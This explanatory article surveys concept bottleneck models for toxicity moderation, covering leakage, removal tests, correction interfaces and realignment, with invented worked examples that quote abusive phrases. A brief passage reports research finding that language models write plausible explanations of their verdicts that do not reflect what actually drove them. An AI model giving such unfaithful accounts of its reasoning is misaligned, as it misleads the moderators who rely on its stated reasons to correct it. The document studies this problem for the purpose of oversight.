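The Speech Concept Bottleneck Model, the system with 244 adjectives, doesn't need people to label concepts by hand. It gets its concept values from Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, which Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues used without any training of their own. They chose the version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

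For each adjective, the system asks Llama whether it describes the post. Llama assigns a probability to each candidate for the first piece of its answer, and the system adds up the probabilities of every spelling of "yes". If "Yes" had probability 0.55 for "condemning" and the vermin comment, "yes" 0.06 and "YES" 0.01, the concept value would be 0.62. The same model and prompt give the same value every time. Recording Llama's answer instead would give only 0 or 1, and the answer could change between runs because language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability. Adding up probabilities this way misses affirmative answers that start differently, such as "It does", and requires access to the probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their closed models.

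The 244 values then pass through a *relevance gate*, which gives each adjective a multiplier between 0 and 1:

gated values = sigmoid(W × values) · values

Here sigmoid is the logistic function from the toy formula, W is a table of 244 × 244 learned weights, and the dot means multiplying each adjective's value by its own multiplier, so an adjective with a multiplier near 0 hardly counts. A small neural network with one hidden layer then turns the gated values into a probability for each class, such as offensive or not offensive. The gate and this network together have about 76,000 parameters to train, while XLM-RoBERTa-large, the conventional text classifier that did best on average in the comparison, has about 560 million.

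The two systems' macro-F1 scores were:

| Task | Adjective model | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| German posts: offensive or not | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| Trolling replies: overt or covert | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| Reddit comments: hate speech, counterspeech or neutral | 0.581 | 0.572 |
| Counterspeech: seven types | 0.630 | 0.746 |
| YouTube comments: counterspeech or not | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Mean | 0.685 | 0.713 |

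Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues round their mean to 0.69. Most of the gap comes from telling types of counterspeech apart, such as citing facts or pointing out hypocrisy, where adjectives that describe tone may not help much. On German offensive posts, the task closest to ordinary toxicity moderation, the bottleneck barely lowered the score. Changing the language model made more difference, and with the older Llama 2 the mean was only 0.655. A platform could therefore improve the concept values without labelling any concepts by switching to a better language model, though it would have to retrain the gate and the small network.

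Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also built a version that gives the small network a conventional encoding of the text alongside the adjectives. Its mean score was 0.696, a gain of about 0.01. But the encoding lets the text affect the decision without going through the adjectives, so moderators on a platform using this version would lose the ability to cleanly correct a decision by changing them.

Even without a side channel, corrections could have unexpected effects in this system. Each multiplier in the gate depends on all 244 values, so changing "insulting" also changes how much "condemning" and every other adjective counts. The effect of a correction therefore depends on the rest of the post, whereas in the toy formula a moderator can work it out in advance. The training is also sequential in Koh and colleagues' sense, because the gate and the small network learned from Llama's values, not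 from people's. If Llama is unreliable on an adjective, the network may have learned to ignore that adjective. None of the six research aims behind the experiments was to test what happens when a person changes a value.

It is also unclear how closely the values follow an adjective's meaning. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added a definition of the adjective to the prompt, the new values correlated only moderately with the old ones, at 0.63 for the German posts and 0.59 for the YouTube comments. Accuracy on the German posts fell only from 0.781 to 0.778. A moderator who corrects a value is applying a definition, but good accuracy doesn't show that the values match the definitions in a platform's policy, since two quite different sets of values gave about the same accuracy. Checking the match would require comparing the values with people's labels on at least a sample of posts.

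The method is also slow, because every post requires one question per adjective. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues speed it up by processing the fixed opening of the prompt once and reusing the result, but 244 questions per comment would still be too many for a busy site. A site could ask them only about posts already in the review queue, or use a much shorter list of concepts.

### Learning concepts without labels

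Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, dispense with the list of concepts as well as the labels. They start from ModernBERT, a network that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and refines that list layer by layer. They then attach small modules, called adapters, to several of the layers. A post goes through the following steps:

1. At each chosen layer, an adapter compresses a token's numbers and converts them into a fixed set of concept values.
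2. A gate multiplies each concept value by a number between 0 and 1, so a concept can count for "vermin" and be suppressed for "yesterday".
3. A weighted average over the tokens gives one set of concept values per layer.
4. For each label the system predicts, such as toxicity or threat, another weighted average combines the layers, and a weighted sum of the result gives the score.

Since the last step is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution to a label is the layer's weight times the concept's value times the concept's weight for that label. For example, if the layer weight were 0.4, the concept value −1.2 and the concept weight for the toxic label −1.5, the contribution would be +0.72, so a negative concept value can count as evidence of toxicity.

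Ranjbar and colleagues trained the system on about 1.44 million comments from Civil Comments, using only labels for toxicity and its subtypes. Training penalties pushed the system to use few concepts per comment and to avoid concepts that duplicate each other. An average comment had about 22 active concepts, and the ten largest carried 96% of the total weight. "Threat" and "identity attack" are outputs of this system, not concepts, so a moderator who changed the threat score wouldn't change the toxicity score.

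The loss of accuracy was small, with an F1 score for toxicity of 0.708, against 0.716 for an ordinary ModernBERT classifier trained on the same data. Averaged over toxicity and five subtypes, the score was 0.579 against 0.594. The larger gap in the average suggests that scores fell more for the subtypes than for overall toxicity. That would fit Ranjbar and colleagues' results on emotions, where the bottleneck lowered scores most on rare labels. It would also matter for moderation, because threats are rare in the comments but among the most urgent to catch. These F1 scores aren't comparable with the adjective model's, which come from different datasets and tasks.

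Ranjbar and colleagues name the concepts only after training. For each one, they collect the phrases and example comments that produce the strongest values. Two language models suggest names based on this evidence, and a third chooses between them. Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that some names are too broad or only partly supported, and that some describe the comments with low values instead of those with high ones. Some concepts mix topic, grammar and emotion and have no good name.

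This makes corrections much harder to define. Suppose the vermin comment has a value of 1.8 on a concept that the language models named "hostile group comparison". A moderator sees that the writer is quoting someone and wants to correct the value, but there is no true value to enter because nobody labelled the concept. Entering zero would remove the concept's contribution without recording that the comparison is a quotation, and the training may never have produced a concept for quotation. Engineers can still learn a lot from such a system, such as which concepts drive the false alarms. When Ranjbar and colleagues removed the most influential concepts, the scores changed considerably. But a moderator who has to apply a written rule needs concepts that someone defined before the training.

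Human labels are therefore hard to avoid, though a bottleneck may need fewer examples than an ordinary classifier. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray experiment, a sequentially trained bottleneck matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data, but there was no such saving on bird photographs. Labels also don't guarantee that the concepts are free of bias. When the backgrounds of the bird photographs were swapped, the ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the bottleneck models 48–50%, because the bottlenecks' concepts depended less on the background. In a toxicity dataset, a word like "Black" or "gay" that often appears near abuse would play the same role as the background. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a bottleneck can still encode such words in its concepts, and they had to add a separate gate to reduce the words' influence.

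### Converting an existing classifier

A platform that already has a good toxicity classifier may not want to train a new one. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the existing network up to one of its last layers and replace what comes after. Their experiments used images, but the steps would carry over to text. For "quotes someone else's abuse", a platform would collect perhaps 50 posts that quote abuse and 50 that don't, run them all through the classifier, and save the list of numbers that the chosen layer produces for each. A simple linear method then finds the direction in which the two groups differ most clearly. The concept value of a new post is how far its numbers lie along that direction:

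concept value = (the post's numbers · the direction) / (length of the direction)²

Once every concept has a direction, the platform trains a new f to predict the decision from the concept values. This f is usually a weighted sum with few non-zero weights. The examples that define the concepts don't have to come from the classifier's own training data, and the method needs far fewer of them than Koh and colleagues' design, which required about 20 times as many annotations to reach a similar accuracy on birds. The concept values can be negative or greater than 1, so they aren't probabilities, and an interface would have to convert them before a moderator could sensibly edit them.

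How much accuracy a classifier loses by deciding through concepts depends on the concepts. A skin lesion classifier that used only eight concepts scored 0.947, down from 0.963, on a measure where 1 is perfect. On a set of everyday images with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute to concepts too coarse for such fine distinctions. Their hybrid adds a second predictor to make up for what the concepts miss, and it brought accuracy back to 68%. But the second predictor works from the network's internal numbers, so it is another side channel, and correcting a concept doesn't change its output.

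A more basic limit is that the method can only find a direction for something the network already represents. A toxicity classifier that learned to react to "vermin" wherever it occurs may not represent the difference between quoted and direct abuse. Consistent with this, Koh and colleagues got 9% of the values wrong when they tried to read bird concepts out of an ordinary network, compared with 3% in a network trained to predict those concepts.

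Ranjbar and colleagues tried something similar on text. They trained RoBERTa, another text network, to recognise emotions, then froze it and trained only the concept adapters and the final predictor on top. This version's macro-F1 was 0.509, against 0.523 for the original classifier and 0.459 when they trained the network and the adapters together. For emotions, converting a finished classifier therefore worked better than building the concepts in from the start. They didn't test this version on toxicity, and its concepts were again unlabelled.

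Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave the whole network in place and make it respond to corrections. They first train a *probe*, a small model that estimates the concepts from the numbers at one of the network's layers. When someone corrects a concept, an algorithm searches for new numbers z′ that agree with the correction according to the probe but stay close to the original numbers z:

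z′ minimises λ × (probe's error on the corrected concepts) + distance(z, z′)

The rest of the network then computes a new decision from z′. A larger λ here puts more weight on agreeing with the correction.

The search isn't enough by itself, as an invented network with only two numbers at this layer shows. Suppose the vermin comment gives z = (2, −1), and the probe computes quotation as the logistic function of twice the second number, which gives 0.12. A moderator says that the comment is a quotation, and the algorithm aims for a probe value of 0.95, since a logistic function never reaches 1. The nearest numbers that achieve this are (2, 1.47). If the network computes the toxicity score by applying the logistic function to the first number minus 0.2 times the second, the score falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, because the rest of the network hardly uses the number that the correction changed.

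Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tune the later layers. They measure how well a network responds to corrections, which they call its *intervenability*, as the average error in its decisions before correction minus the average error afterwards. They then train the network to make good decisions from the corrected numbers. In the example, this might change the score to the logistic function of the first number minus twice the second minus 2. The comment would then score 0.88 before the correction and 0.05 after. The earlier layers don't change, so any other system that uses their output is unaffected.

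In experiments with synthetic data, the fine-tuned networks responded to corrections about as well as concept bottleneck models did. Corrections still had some effect when only 50 examples had concept labels. Laguna and colleagues also tested a set of concepts that left out some of what was relevant to the decision, as almost any list for toxicity would. The fine-tuned network stayed more accurate than the bottleneck model in that test, while corrections to a converted model like Yuksekgonul and colleagues' made its decisions worse. On chest x-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than the bottleneck models did. However, the bottleneck models in these comparisons were jointly trained, and Koh and colleagues had found that independently trained ones respond better to corrections.

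A platform that used this method for toxicity would also have to present the concept values carefully. They come from the probe, and the network doesn't compute its decision from them. Before anyone makes a correction, the score can depend on things in the post that no concept describes, so a moderator who sees "attack on a group 0.90" next to a score of 0.83 can't assume that the concept value led to the score.

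## Checking that the stated reasons drive the decision

A concept value can look like a good explanation of a score without having affected it. If a separate network produces the score, correcting the value doesn't change the score. If the system has a side channel, meaning that some information reaches the score without passing through the concepts, the correction changes the score too little. A correction can also move the score in the wrong direction when the value carries information beyond what the concept's name describes. These problems aren't visible on screen, so a platform has to test for them before moderators start correcting values.

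### Removing concepts and recomputing the score

A tester can check the stated reasons for a decision by setting the few concepts that contributed most to zero and noting how far the score falls. The tester then restores them and repeats the test with the same number of randomly chosen concepts. In the toy formula, the dehumanising comparison contributes most to the vermin comment's score, and removing it lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.43. Removing the threat value lowers it only to 0.79. If the score came from a separate network, neither removal would change it.

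Ranjbar and colleagues ran this test on their gated concept adapters, which learn concepts without labels. On comments that the system had correctly flagged as toxic, removing the most supportive concepts lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.347 on average. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it by 0.003. They conclude that the system's final step relies on these concepts, but caution that the result doesn't show that a concept's name matches its meaning.

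Their results on emotions support the caution. A version trained without the penalties that keep concepts few and distinct had concepts that overlapped more, and its predictions drew on more of them. Yet its gap between targeted and random removal was larger, at 0.37 compared with 0.28 for the main version. A large gap can therefore come from concepts that a person would find harder to read.

The difference between 0.347 and 0.003 is also partly due to how the system works. Its score comes from a weighted sum of concept values, so removing the largest positive terms was almost certain to lower it. Few concepts were active in an average comment, so the randomly chosen ones mostly contributed almost nothing. Removing randomly chosen active concepts would be a harder comparison.

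The toxicity figures also leave out false alarms, the decisions moderators most need to understand. The comment "What a load of rubbish!" was labelled non-toxic but got a toxicity probability of 0.93. The main evidence came from concepts associated with dismissive language. Running the removal test on such comments would show whether the concept a moderator wants to correct is the one that raised the score.

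A simpler check detects side channels. If a tester sets every concept to zero for a thousand different posts, a true bottleneck gives them all the same score, because the score depends only on the concepts. Any differences must come from the text by another route.

### Comparing names with posts

Ranjbar and colleagues named their concepts after training, so they audited the names separately. They sampled 100 concepts from the toxicity system and gave an automated auditor each concept's name, the phrases that pushed its value in either direction, and example comments when available. The auditor didn't see the toxicity labels. It rated each name from 1 to 5 for grounding in the evidence, coherence and specificity. A name passed if at least two of three audits gave it at least 4 for grounding and coherence and at least 3 for specificity.

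Of the 100 names, 62 passed. One that failed was "Possessive Noun Phrase / Anti-Muslim sentiment", whose main evidence was crude sexual language. A moderator who lowered that value because a comment wasn't anti-Muslim would instead have changed how much the comment's sexual language counted.

The 62% is a rough figure. The auditors were programs, and moderators might be stricter about names they had to apply to a written rule. The three audits also agreed less on toxicity (0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on emotions (0.67) or news topics (0.64).

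If a platform defines its concepts in advance, it can audit them by comparing the classifier's value for each concept with moderators' labels on new posts. The sample needs posts in which only one concept applies, such as a polite threat or an insult without a threat. Threats and general hostility often occur together, so without these posts, a value that measures hostility could be mistaken for one that measures threats.

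### When the insult value contains the verdict

Even a concept that passes a name audit can carry something extra. Suppose an invented site removes insults against other users but allows insults against politicians. Its classifier has a concept for insults but none for their target. After joint training, it gives 100 comments these values:

| Comments | Insult value | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
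| 20 that insult a user | 0.95 | Remove |
| 20 that insult a politician | 0.60 | Keep |
| 60 that insult nobody | 0.05 | Keep |

The final step has learned to remove any comment with an insult score above 0.8, so every decision is correct. The insult scores also look perfect if any value above 0.5 counts as "insult present". But the difference between 0.60 and 0.95 encodes the verdict, not whether the comment is an insult.

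Now a reader reports "The minister is a clown". The comment is plainly an insult, so a moderator corrects its value from 0.60 to 1. The correction is accurate, but it puts the value above 0.8, so the site removes a comment that its rules allow and that it would otherwise have kept.

This is an example of leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it for each concept as

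leakage = [I(concept value; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label)

H(label) is the initial uncertainty about the label, and I is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Negative results count as zero. In the example, knowing whether a comment is an insult removes 45% of the uncertainty about the decision. Knowing the insult value removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.55. A companion score measures how much one concept's value reveals about the other concepts, beyond what the true concepts would reveal.

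Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost identical accuracy on both concepts and labels. In one pair, trained on images of simple shapes, both models had an accuracy of 1.000 on both. When the team replaced all the concept values with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points below the accuracy that those concepts allowed. The leakier models in the other two pairs fell short by 30 and 14 points.

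Across eight datasets, the correlation between the label leakage score and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The datasets contained tables and images, including images of birds and skin lesions, but no text. A platform would have to test how well the score predicts the loss in toxicity classifiers.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes another check. A tester ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, then trains a simple classifier on the model's values for only the least correlated concepts. This classifier should predict the label poorly. On a news site, for example, "protected characteristic" might correlate only weakly with rule-breaking, since many harmless comments mention religion. If the model's values for that concept alone predicted removals well, they would have to contain information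 about something else.

A platform needs both a leakage test and a removal test, because a model can pass either one and fail the other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four kinds of concept model. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for label leakage, while a model called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so it would fail a removal test. The leaky insult model would pass that test, because its decisions do depend on the insult value.

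### Preventing leakage or putting up with it

Parisini and colleagues found several causes of leakage in their experiments. One was giving too little weight to the concept labels in joint training. Another was letting a concept take any value when its labels are only yes or no, which leaves room for extra information. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the label depended on combinations of concepts, using a weighted sum as the final step increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. A site with several rules could have this problem, because a single weighted sum can't always express rules that each require their own combination of concepts.

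Rounding each value to 0 or 1 and training the two functions independently prevents leakage. In the insult example, both kinds of insult would then have the value 1, so the final step couldn't tell them apart and could reach at most 80% accuracy. Parisini and colleagues recommend first checking whether the list of concepts is complete, by training the final step on people's concept labels alone. If even a complex network can't predict the decisions from those labels, the list is incomplete. Here the obvious fix is to add a concept for insults against politicians.

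*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that banning leakage leads to worse decisions, because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. It holds that some leakage can be benign if the model stays accurate and corrections still improve it. To encourage this, the paper adds a training penalty for errors the model still makes when every concept is set to its true value.

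But a moderator with 18 seconds won't correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone corrects only some of them. They trained bird classifiers with 50 concepts and a side channel, then simulated correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average error, but in 91% of the orders the error was at some point higher than before any correction. An additional penalty, applied whenever correcting one more concept makes a prediction worse, cut that share to 51% and barely changed accuracy.

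The problem was smaller than these percentages suggest. The average error at the worst point of an order rose by only 0.0054 under the first penalty and by 0.0004 with the second added. These are averages over many images, so a single correction could do much more damage. Harm was also more common when the concepts left out more of what determined the species. This could also happen with toxicity, where any short list of concepts will leave something out.

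Correcting only some of the values can make the score worse even without leakage, because wrong values sometimes cancel out. Suppose another classifier gives the vermin comment 0.2 for attack on a group, 0.3 for dehumanising comparison, 0 for threat and 0.1 for quotation. The toy formula gives a score of 0.20, and the comment rightly stays up. After a reader reports it, a moderator correctly raises the attack and comparison values to 1 but overlooks the quotation. The score rises to 0.83, and drops to 0.12 only when someone corrects the quotation value too.

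### Diagnosing a classifier from outside

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the classifier has made its decision. One of the older methods uses a *concept activation vector* only to diagnose the classifier, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same kind of direction to convert one. An engineer shifts a post's internal numbers slightly along the "identity attack" direction and checks whether the toxicity score rises. If it rises sharply for harmless posts about religion, the classifier is probably too sensitive to that concept.

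Garg and colleagues used a newer method, Concept Gradient, which doesn't assume that a concept lies along a straight line. They trained a toxicity classifier, then made a copy and retrained its last layer to predict the five Civil Comments subtypes. For each comment they calculated how the two models respond to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the text:

influence of a concept = (concept slope · toxicity slope) / (length of concept slope)²

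Each slope lists how much a model's output changes as each number changes. If the slope is (2, 0) for "insult" and (1, 3) for toxicity, the influence is 2/4 = 0.5. Moving the numbers along the insult slope until the insult value rises by 0.1 would raise the toxicity output by about 0.05.

On 10,000 test comments, the classifier flagged 71 harmless ones and missed 161 toxic ones. To explain these errors, Garg and colleagues had a language model guess which words caused each one and sort the words into groups. For each group, they then averaged each concept's influence over the comments containing the group's words. A high average could suggest, for instance, that the classifier relies too heavily on the concept "obscene" when a comment contains certain swear words.

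This is useful for engineers, but it has weaknesses as a way to explain errors. The average includes comments that the classifier got right, so a high value doesn't show that the words caused mistakes. It also ignores whether a concept raises or lowers the score, which is the main thing to know about a concept like quotation. The subtype model is weak on threats and identity attacks too, so its slopes for those concepts may be unreliable.

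Garg and colleagues also planned to retrain the classifier on toxic sentences without the suspect words, to see whether those words still had too much influence. They ruled out adding harmless sentences that contain the words, arguing that such words "inherently contribute to toxicity". The vermin comment is one of these harmless sentences, and a classifier that never trains on any will keep flagging it.

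Neither method gives a moderator anything to edit. The insult value belongs to the copied model, and the toxicity classifier never receives it. An engineer can use the diagnosis to collect better training data, but the comment in the queue keeps its score until someone retrains the classifier or overrides the decision.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model that moderates posts can write a paragraph explaining each verdict. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests such explanations by finding which concepts in the input most affect the model's answer and comparing them with the concepts the explanation mentions. In experiments with three language models and two sets of questions, some explanations were plausible but didn't reflect what had affected the answer.

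The same test would suit moderation. A tester could replace "people like her" in the vermin comment with the names of different groups. If the verdict changes from "keep" to "remove" for some groups but the explanation always cites dehumanising language, the explanation omits what decided the case, and a moderator who disputes the point about dehumanising language is disputing the wrong reason. *Walk the Talk?* covered question answering, and its models are at least a year and a half old, so its results don't show how often current models do this in moderation. They do show that a convincing explanation isn't, by itself, evidence of what drove the decision.

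*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) repeats a broader objection that existing faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, and accepts it at least for free-form explanations. A model could cite dehumanising language every time it removes a post, and so be consistent, even if its verdicts depend on the target's identity. Comparing the explanation with people's reasons doesn't solve this, because people disagree about toxicity and often can't put their reasons into words. Even if the two matched, the model could have reached its verdict some other way.

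If a moderator edits the paragraph, the platform could send it back to the model for a new verdict, but it would have to check that the model follows the edit and doesn't judge the post afresh. A stricter design would have one model write the reasons and another decide from them without seeing the post. This is a concept bottleneck written in sentences, and it can also leak. If the reasons begin "This vicious comment", that wording gives away the first model's verdict, and the second model may rely on it instead of the reasons that follow.

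### An acceptance test

The remaining check is to edit the post, or change the concept values directly as a moderator would, and see whether the system responds as it should. If the vermin comment began "I told his sister" instead of "he told my sister", the quotation value should fall and the score should rise. Changing "sister" to "brother" should make almost no difference. When Ranjbar and colleagues swapped identity words, the toxicity output before the logistic function moved by 0.45 on average, enough to take a score from 0.50 to 0.61. A gate they trained afterwards to reduce this sensitivity lowered the average to 0.24 but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

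A platform could run four tests before launch and repeat them whenever it retrains the model:

| Test | What to do | Grounds for rejecting the system |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Set the most supportive concepts to zero, then equally many active ones at random. Include false alarms. | The two falls are similar, or scores still differ between posts when every concept is zero. |
| Leakage | Compare how well concept values and moderators' concept labels predict the decision. | The values predict it much better than the labels do. |
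| Name audit | Have moderators label new posts for each concept without seeing the values. | The values and labels often disagree, especially on posts where only one concept applies. |
| Deliberate edits | Change the wording of posts, then correct one or two wrong concept values at a time. | Irrelevant changes move the score, or correct changes often make the decision worse. |

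## Designing the correction

If moderators can't record their real objection to a score, some will record a false one to get the decision they want. The following example shows how this happens. All its numbers are invented, and its concepts and weights differ from those in the earlier toy formula:

score = logistic(−3 + 2.5 × insult + 4 × threat + 3.5 × identity attack + 0.5 × profanity − 2.5 × quotation)

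The site hides any post that scores above 0.5 until a moderator has looked at it. A user writes:

> Got this in my messages today: "You lot are a bloody disease, go back where you came from." How do I report it?

The classifier gives this post 0.6 for insult, 0 for threat, 0.9 for identity attack, 0.4 for profanity and 0.1 for quotation. The sum is −3 + 1.5 + 0 + 3.15 + 0.2 − 0.25 = 1.6, which makes the score 0.83, so the site hides the post. A moderator sees that the post is quoting someone else's abuse and sets quotation to 1. The sum drops to −0.65 and the score to 0.34, and the post reappears.

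If the classifier had no quotation concept, it would score the post 0.86, and no truthful correction would bring the score below 0.5. Even falsely setting both insult and profanity to 0 would only lower it to 0.54. To clear the post by changing values, the moderator would have to lower identity attack. Changing it from 0.9 to 0.1 would bring the score to 0.28. This would correct the decision but leave a false record that "You lot are a bloody disease" isn't an attack on a group. If the user then reported the sender, the site's own log would contradict the complaint.

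### Four kinds of disagreement

A moderator can disagree with this classifier in four ways, and a concept correction is the right response to only one of them.

| Disagreement | In the example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Quotation is 0.1, though the post quotes abuse | Concept correction |
| Wrong weight | All the values are right, but quotation lowers the score too little | Decision override, marked "values right, score wrong" |
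| Missing concept | The classifier has no quotation concept | Decision override, marked "no concept for this", with a short note |
| Wrong rule | The policy bans such language even in quotations, and the moderator thinks it shouldn't | Objection sent to the policy's owner |

The example also contains a wrong weight. Suppose a more thorough moderator sets quotation to 1 and also sets insult and attack on a group to 1, because the quoted message is both. All three corrections are accurate, but the score is now 0.67 and the post stays hidden. The first moderator succeeded only because the classifier had underrated the insult. With a weight of −3.5 for quotation, the thorough moderator's score would have been 0.43. But a weight applies to every post on the site, so moderators shouldn't be able to change one while working through a queue. They need a way to override the score for a single post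 and a way to tell the people who maintain the formula what went wrong.

When the rule itself is wrong, the classifier has still applied it correctly. A moderator who overrides the rule every time is replacing it with their own, so the classifier's decision should stand unless the policy's owner grants an exception.

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) similarly distinguishes errors in the concept values from errors in the step that turns them into a decision, since they need different remedies. It adds that other researchers have dealt with insufficient concept lists by adding concepts, but its own method handles only wrong values.

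Some experimental evidence supports offering both corrections and overrides. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that can pass individual concepts, the final decision or both to a person. They tested it on everyday images with a list of concepts that couldn't distinguish, for example, a deer from a cat. Accuracy was 98.4% when the classifier could pass on both, 91.9% when it could pass on only the final decision, and 90.7% when it could pass on only concepts. These results are for the setting with no penalty for asking a person. Real annotators provided the final answers, but the answers about concepts were assumed to be perfect.

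An override should leave the concept values as they are. Adjusting them to fit the moderator's decision would make the screen look consistent, but in the version without a quotation concept, it would automatically produce the same false value for identity attack. A better design would record the override and then ask the moderator whether any displayed value was wrong.

### Yes/no edits and graded edits

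A slider seems the natural way to edit the classifier's values, which are numbers between 0 and 1. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave sliders to 12 dermatology clinicians diagnosing skin conditions and to 52 of 104 volunteers playing blackjack. The blackjack players made 243 edits. In 160 of these, they either moved the same concept more than once or left it at a middling value, and they returned 60 to roughly where they had started. Much of the time, then, they were exploring how the model reacted. Moderators may want to explore too, but a saved correction is a claim about a post, so the interface could let them preview how the score would change without saving anything.

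Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, chose on/off switches instead. They reasoned that people would have to work out what an intermediate value meant, and that it makes little sense for a bird to have a partly striped chest. In their interface, one click replaced the model's value with the opposite extreme and a second click restored the original. This is simple, but it doesn't let anyone confirm a value. The quoted message has an insult value of 0.6, so the moderator could only use the switch to say that there is no insult. Separate "yes" and "no" buttons would let the moderator give either answer.

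Yes/no answers force people to sound certain. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) argue that this may do more harm than letting people give imprecise probabilities. They had 89 people each describe two birds by dragging bars to show how likely each colour or shape was. People tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and a few were very poor judges of their own certainty. The models also performed poorly when given graded answers, especially if trained only on yes/no labels.

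The difficulty remains when annotators express their confidence in words. In an older set of labels for the same kind of photographs, annotators marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to choose a number for "probably", and their choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy greatly.

For concepts that a written policy defines, buttons for "yes", "no" and "can't tell" seem best. If the platform makes "can't tell" set the concept's value to 0.5, the score of the quoted message falls from 0.83 to 0.65, even though the moderator has learned nothing about the post. It would be safer to leave the value unchanged and either show the moderator more of the thread or pass the post to a colleague.

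### Changing related concepts

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting one value leaves the others unchanged. If someone tells a bird classifier that the wings are white, it doesn't become any more confident that the belly is white, although the two often go together. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network that updates the remaining values after each correction. They call this *concept realignment*:

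new value of a concept = the person's value, if the person has set it; otherwise the small network's estimate from all the current values

To train the small network, Singhi and colleagues simulate a series of corrections on labelled examples and compare the network's estimates with the true concept values after each one. The training needs no labels beyond those used for the bottleneck, and a platform could add the network to a finished classifier without retraining it. On bird photographs, cutting the error in the concept values to a tenth took 11 corrections with realignment and 23 without. Realignment helped much less on photographs of celebrities, which had only eight rather noisy concepts.

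Pugnana and colleagues list three other projects from 2024 that use relationships between concepts to spread a correction, including the stochastic concept bottleneck models of Vandenhirtz and colleagues.

Realignment is riskier for toxicity because it isn't always clear what one concept implies about another. When the moderator sets quotation to 1, identity attack should fall if it means that the writer attacks a group, but not if it means that the post contains such an attack. If annotators weren't given a clear definition, the small network will learn whatever mixture of the two is in their labels. Suppose it lowers identity attack to 0.5 and insult to 0.3. The score drops to 0.06 because the quotation now counts twice, through its own weight and through the lowered values. If the user had also threatened the sender, and the classifier had given threat a value of 0.6, the score would be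 0.40 with realignment and 0.85 without it, so the site would show a real threat because the moderator had correctly marked a quotation.

Learned relationships can also be unfair. In a dataset full of abuse, posts that mention a religion may often be attacks on it. A moderator who confirms that a post mentions a protected characteristic could then raise the post's identity attack value, even if the writer is describing their own faith. Realignment would also spread a moderator's mistakes. Singhi and colleagues' tests don't measure this because every simulated correction was right.

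A cautious version would suggest the new values and let the moderator accept them. A few hand-written rules might be enough for links that follow from the policy. For example, one rule could lower the insult value when a moderator marks the only offensive word as a reclaimed slur.

### Which concept to ask about first

Moderators who have about 18 seconds for a post, like those at Snapchat, can't check every value carefully. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several ways of choosing which concept a person should check next. One is to choose the concept whose value is closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. Another is to choose the concept that contributes most to the decision. A third is to estimate how much an answer would change the decision, weighting each possible answer by the probability the classifier gives it.

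On the bird photographs with 112 concepts, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the most uncertain values were corrected first. On images of skin conditions, the method based on expected change did best, though its advantage over random order was smaller.

None of these three methods would put quotation first for the quoted message. The table shows what the score would become if the moderator answered only one question:

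| Concept | Current value | Score after "no" | Score after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Threat | 0 | 0.83 | above 0.99 |
| Identity attack | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Profanity | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Quotation | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

Insult and profanity are the most uncertain values, identity attack contributes most to the score, and insult has the largest expected change. Quotation ranks lower by all three methods because the classifier is confident that nobody is being quoted. All three methods rely on the classifier's own values, so they are least reliable when it is confidently wrong, as it often is about quotation.

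For moderation, a simpler rule may work better, which is to ask only about concepts where a different answer would move the post across the threshold. In this case that leaves identity attack and quotation, which gives the moderator nine seconds for each. The platform can use its own audits to decide which to ask about first. If moderators found that 30% of low quotation values in the review queue were wrong, but only 5% of high identity attack values were, quotation should come first. Asking only about these concepts can miss a post that needs two corrections to cross the threshold, so the other values should stay visible and editable.

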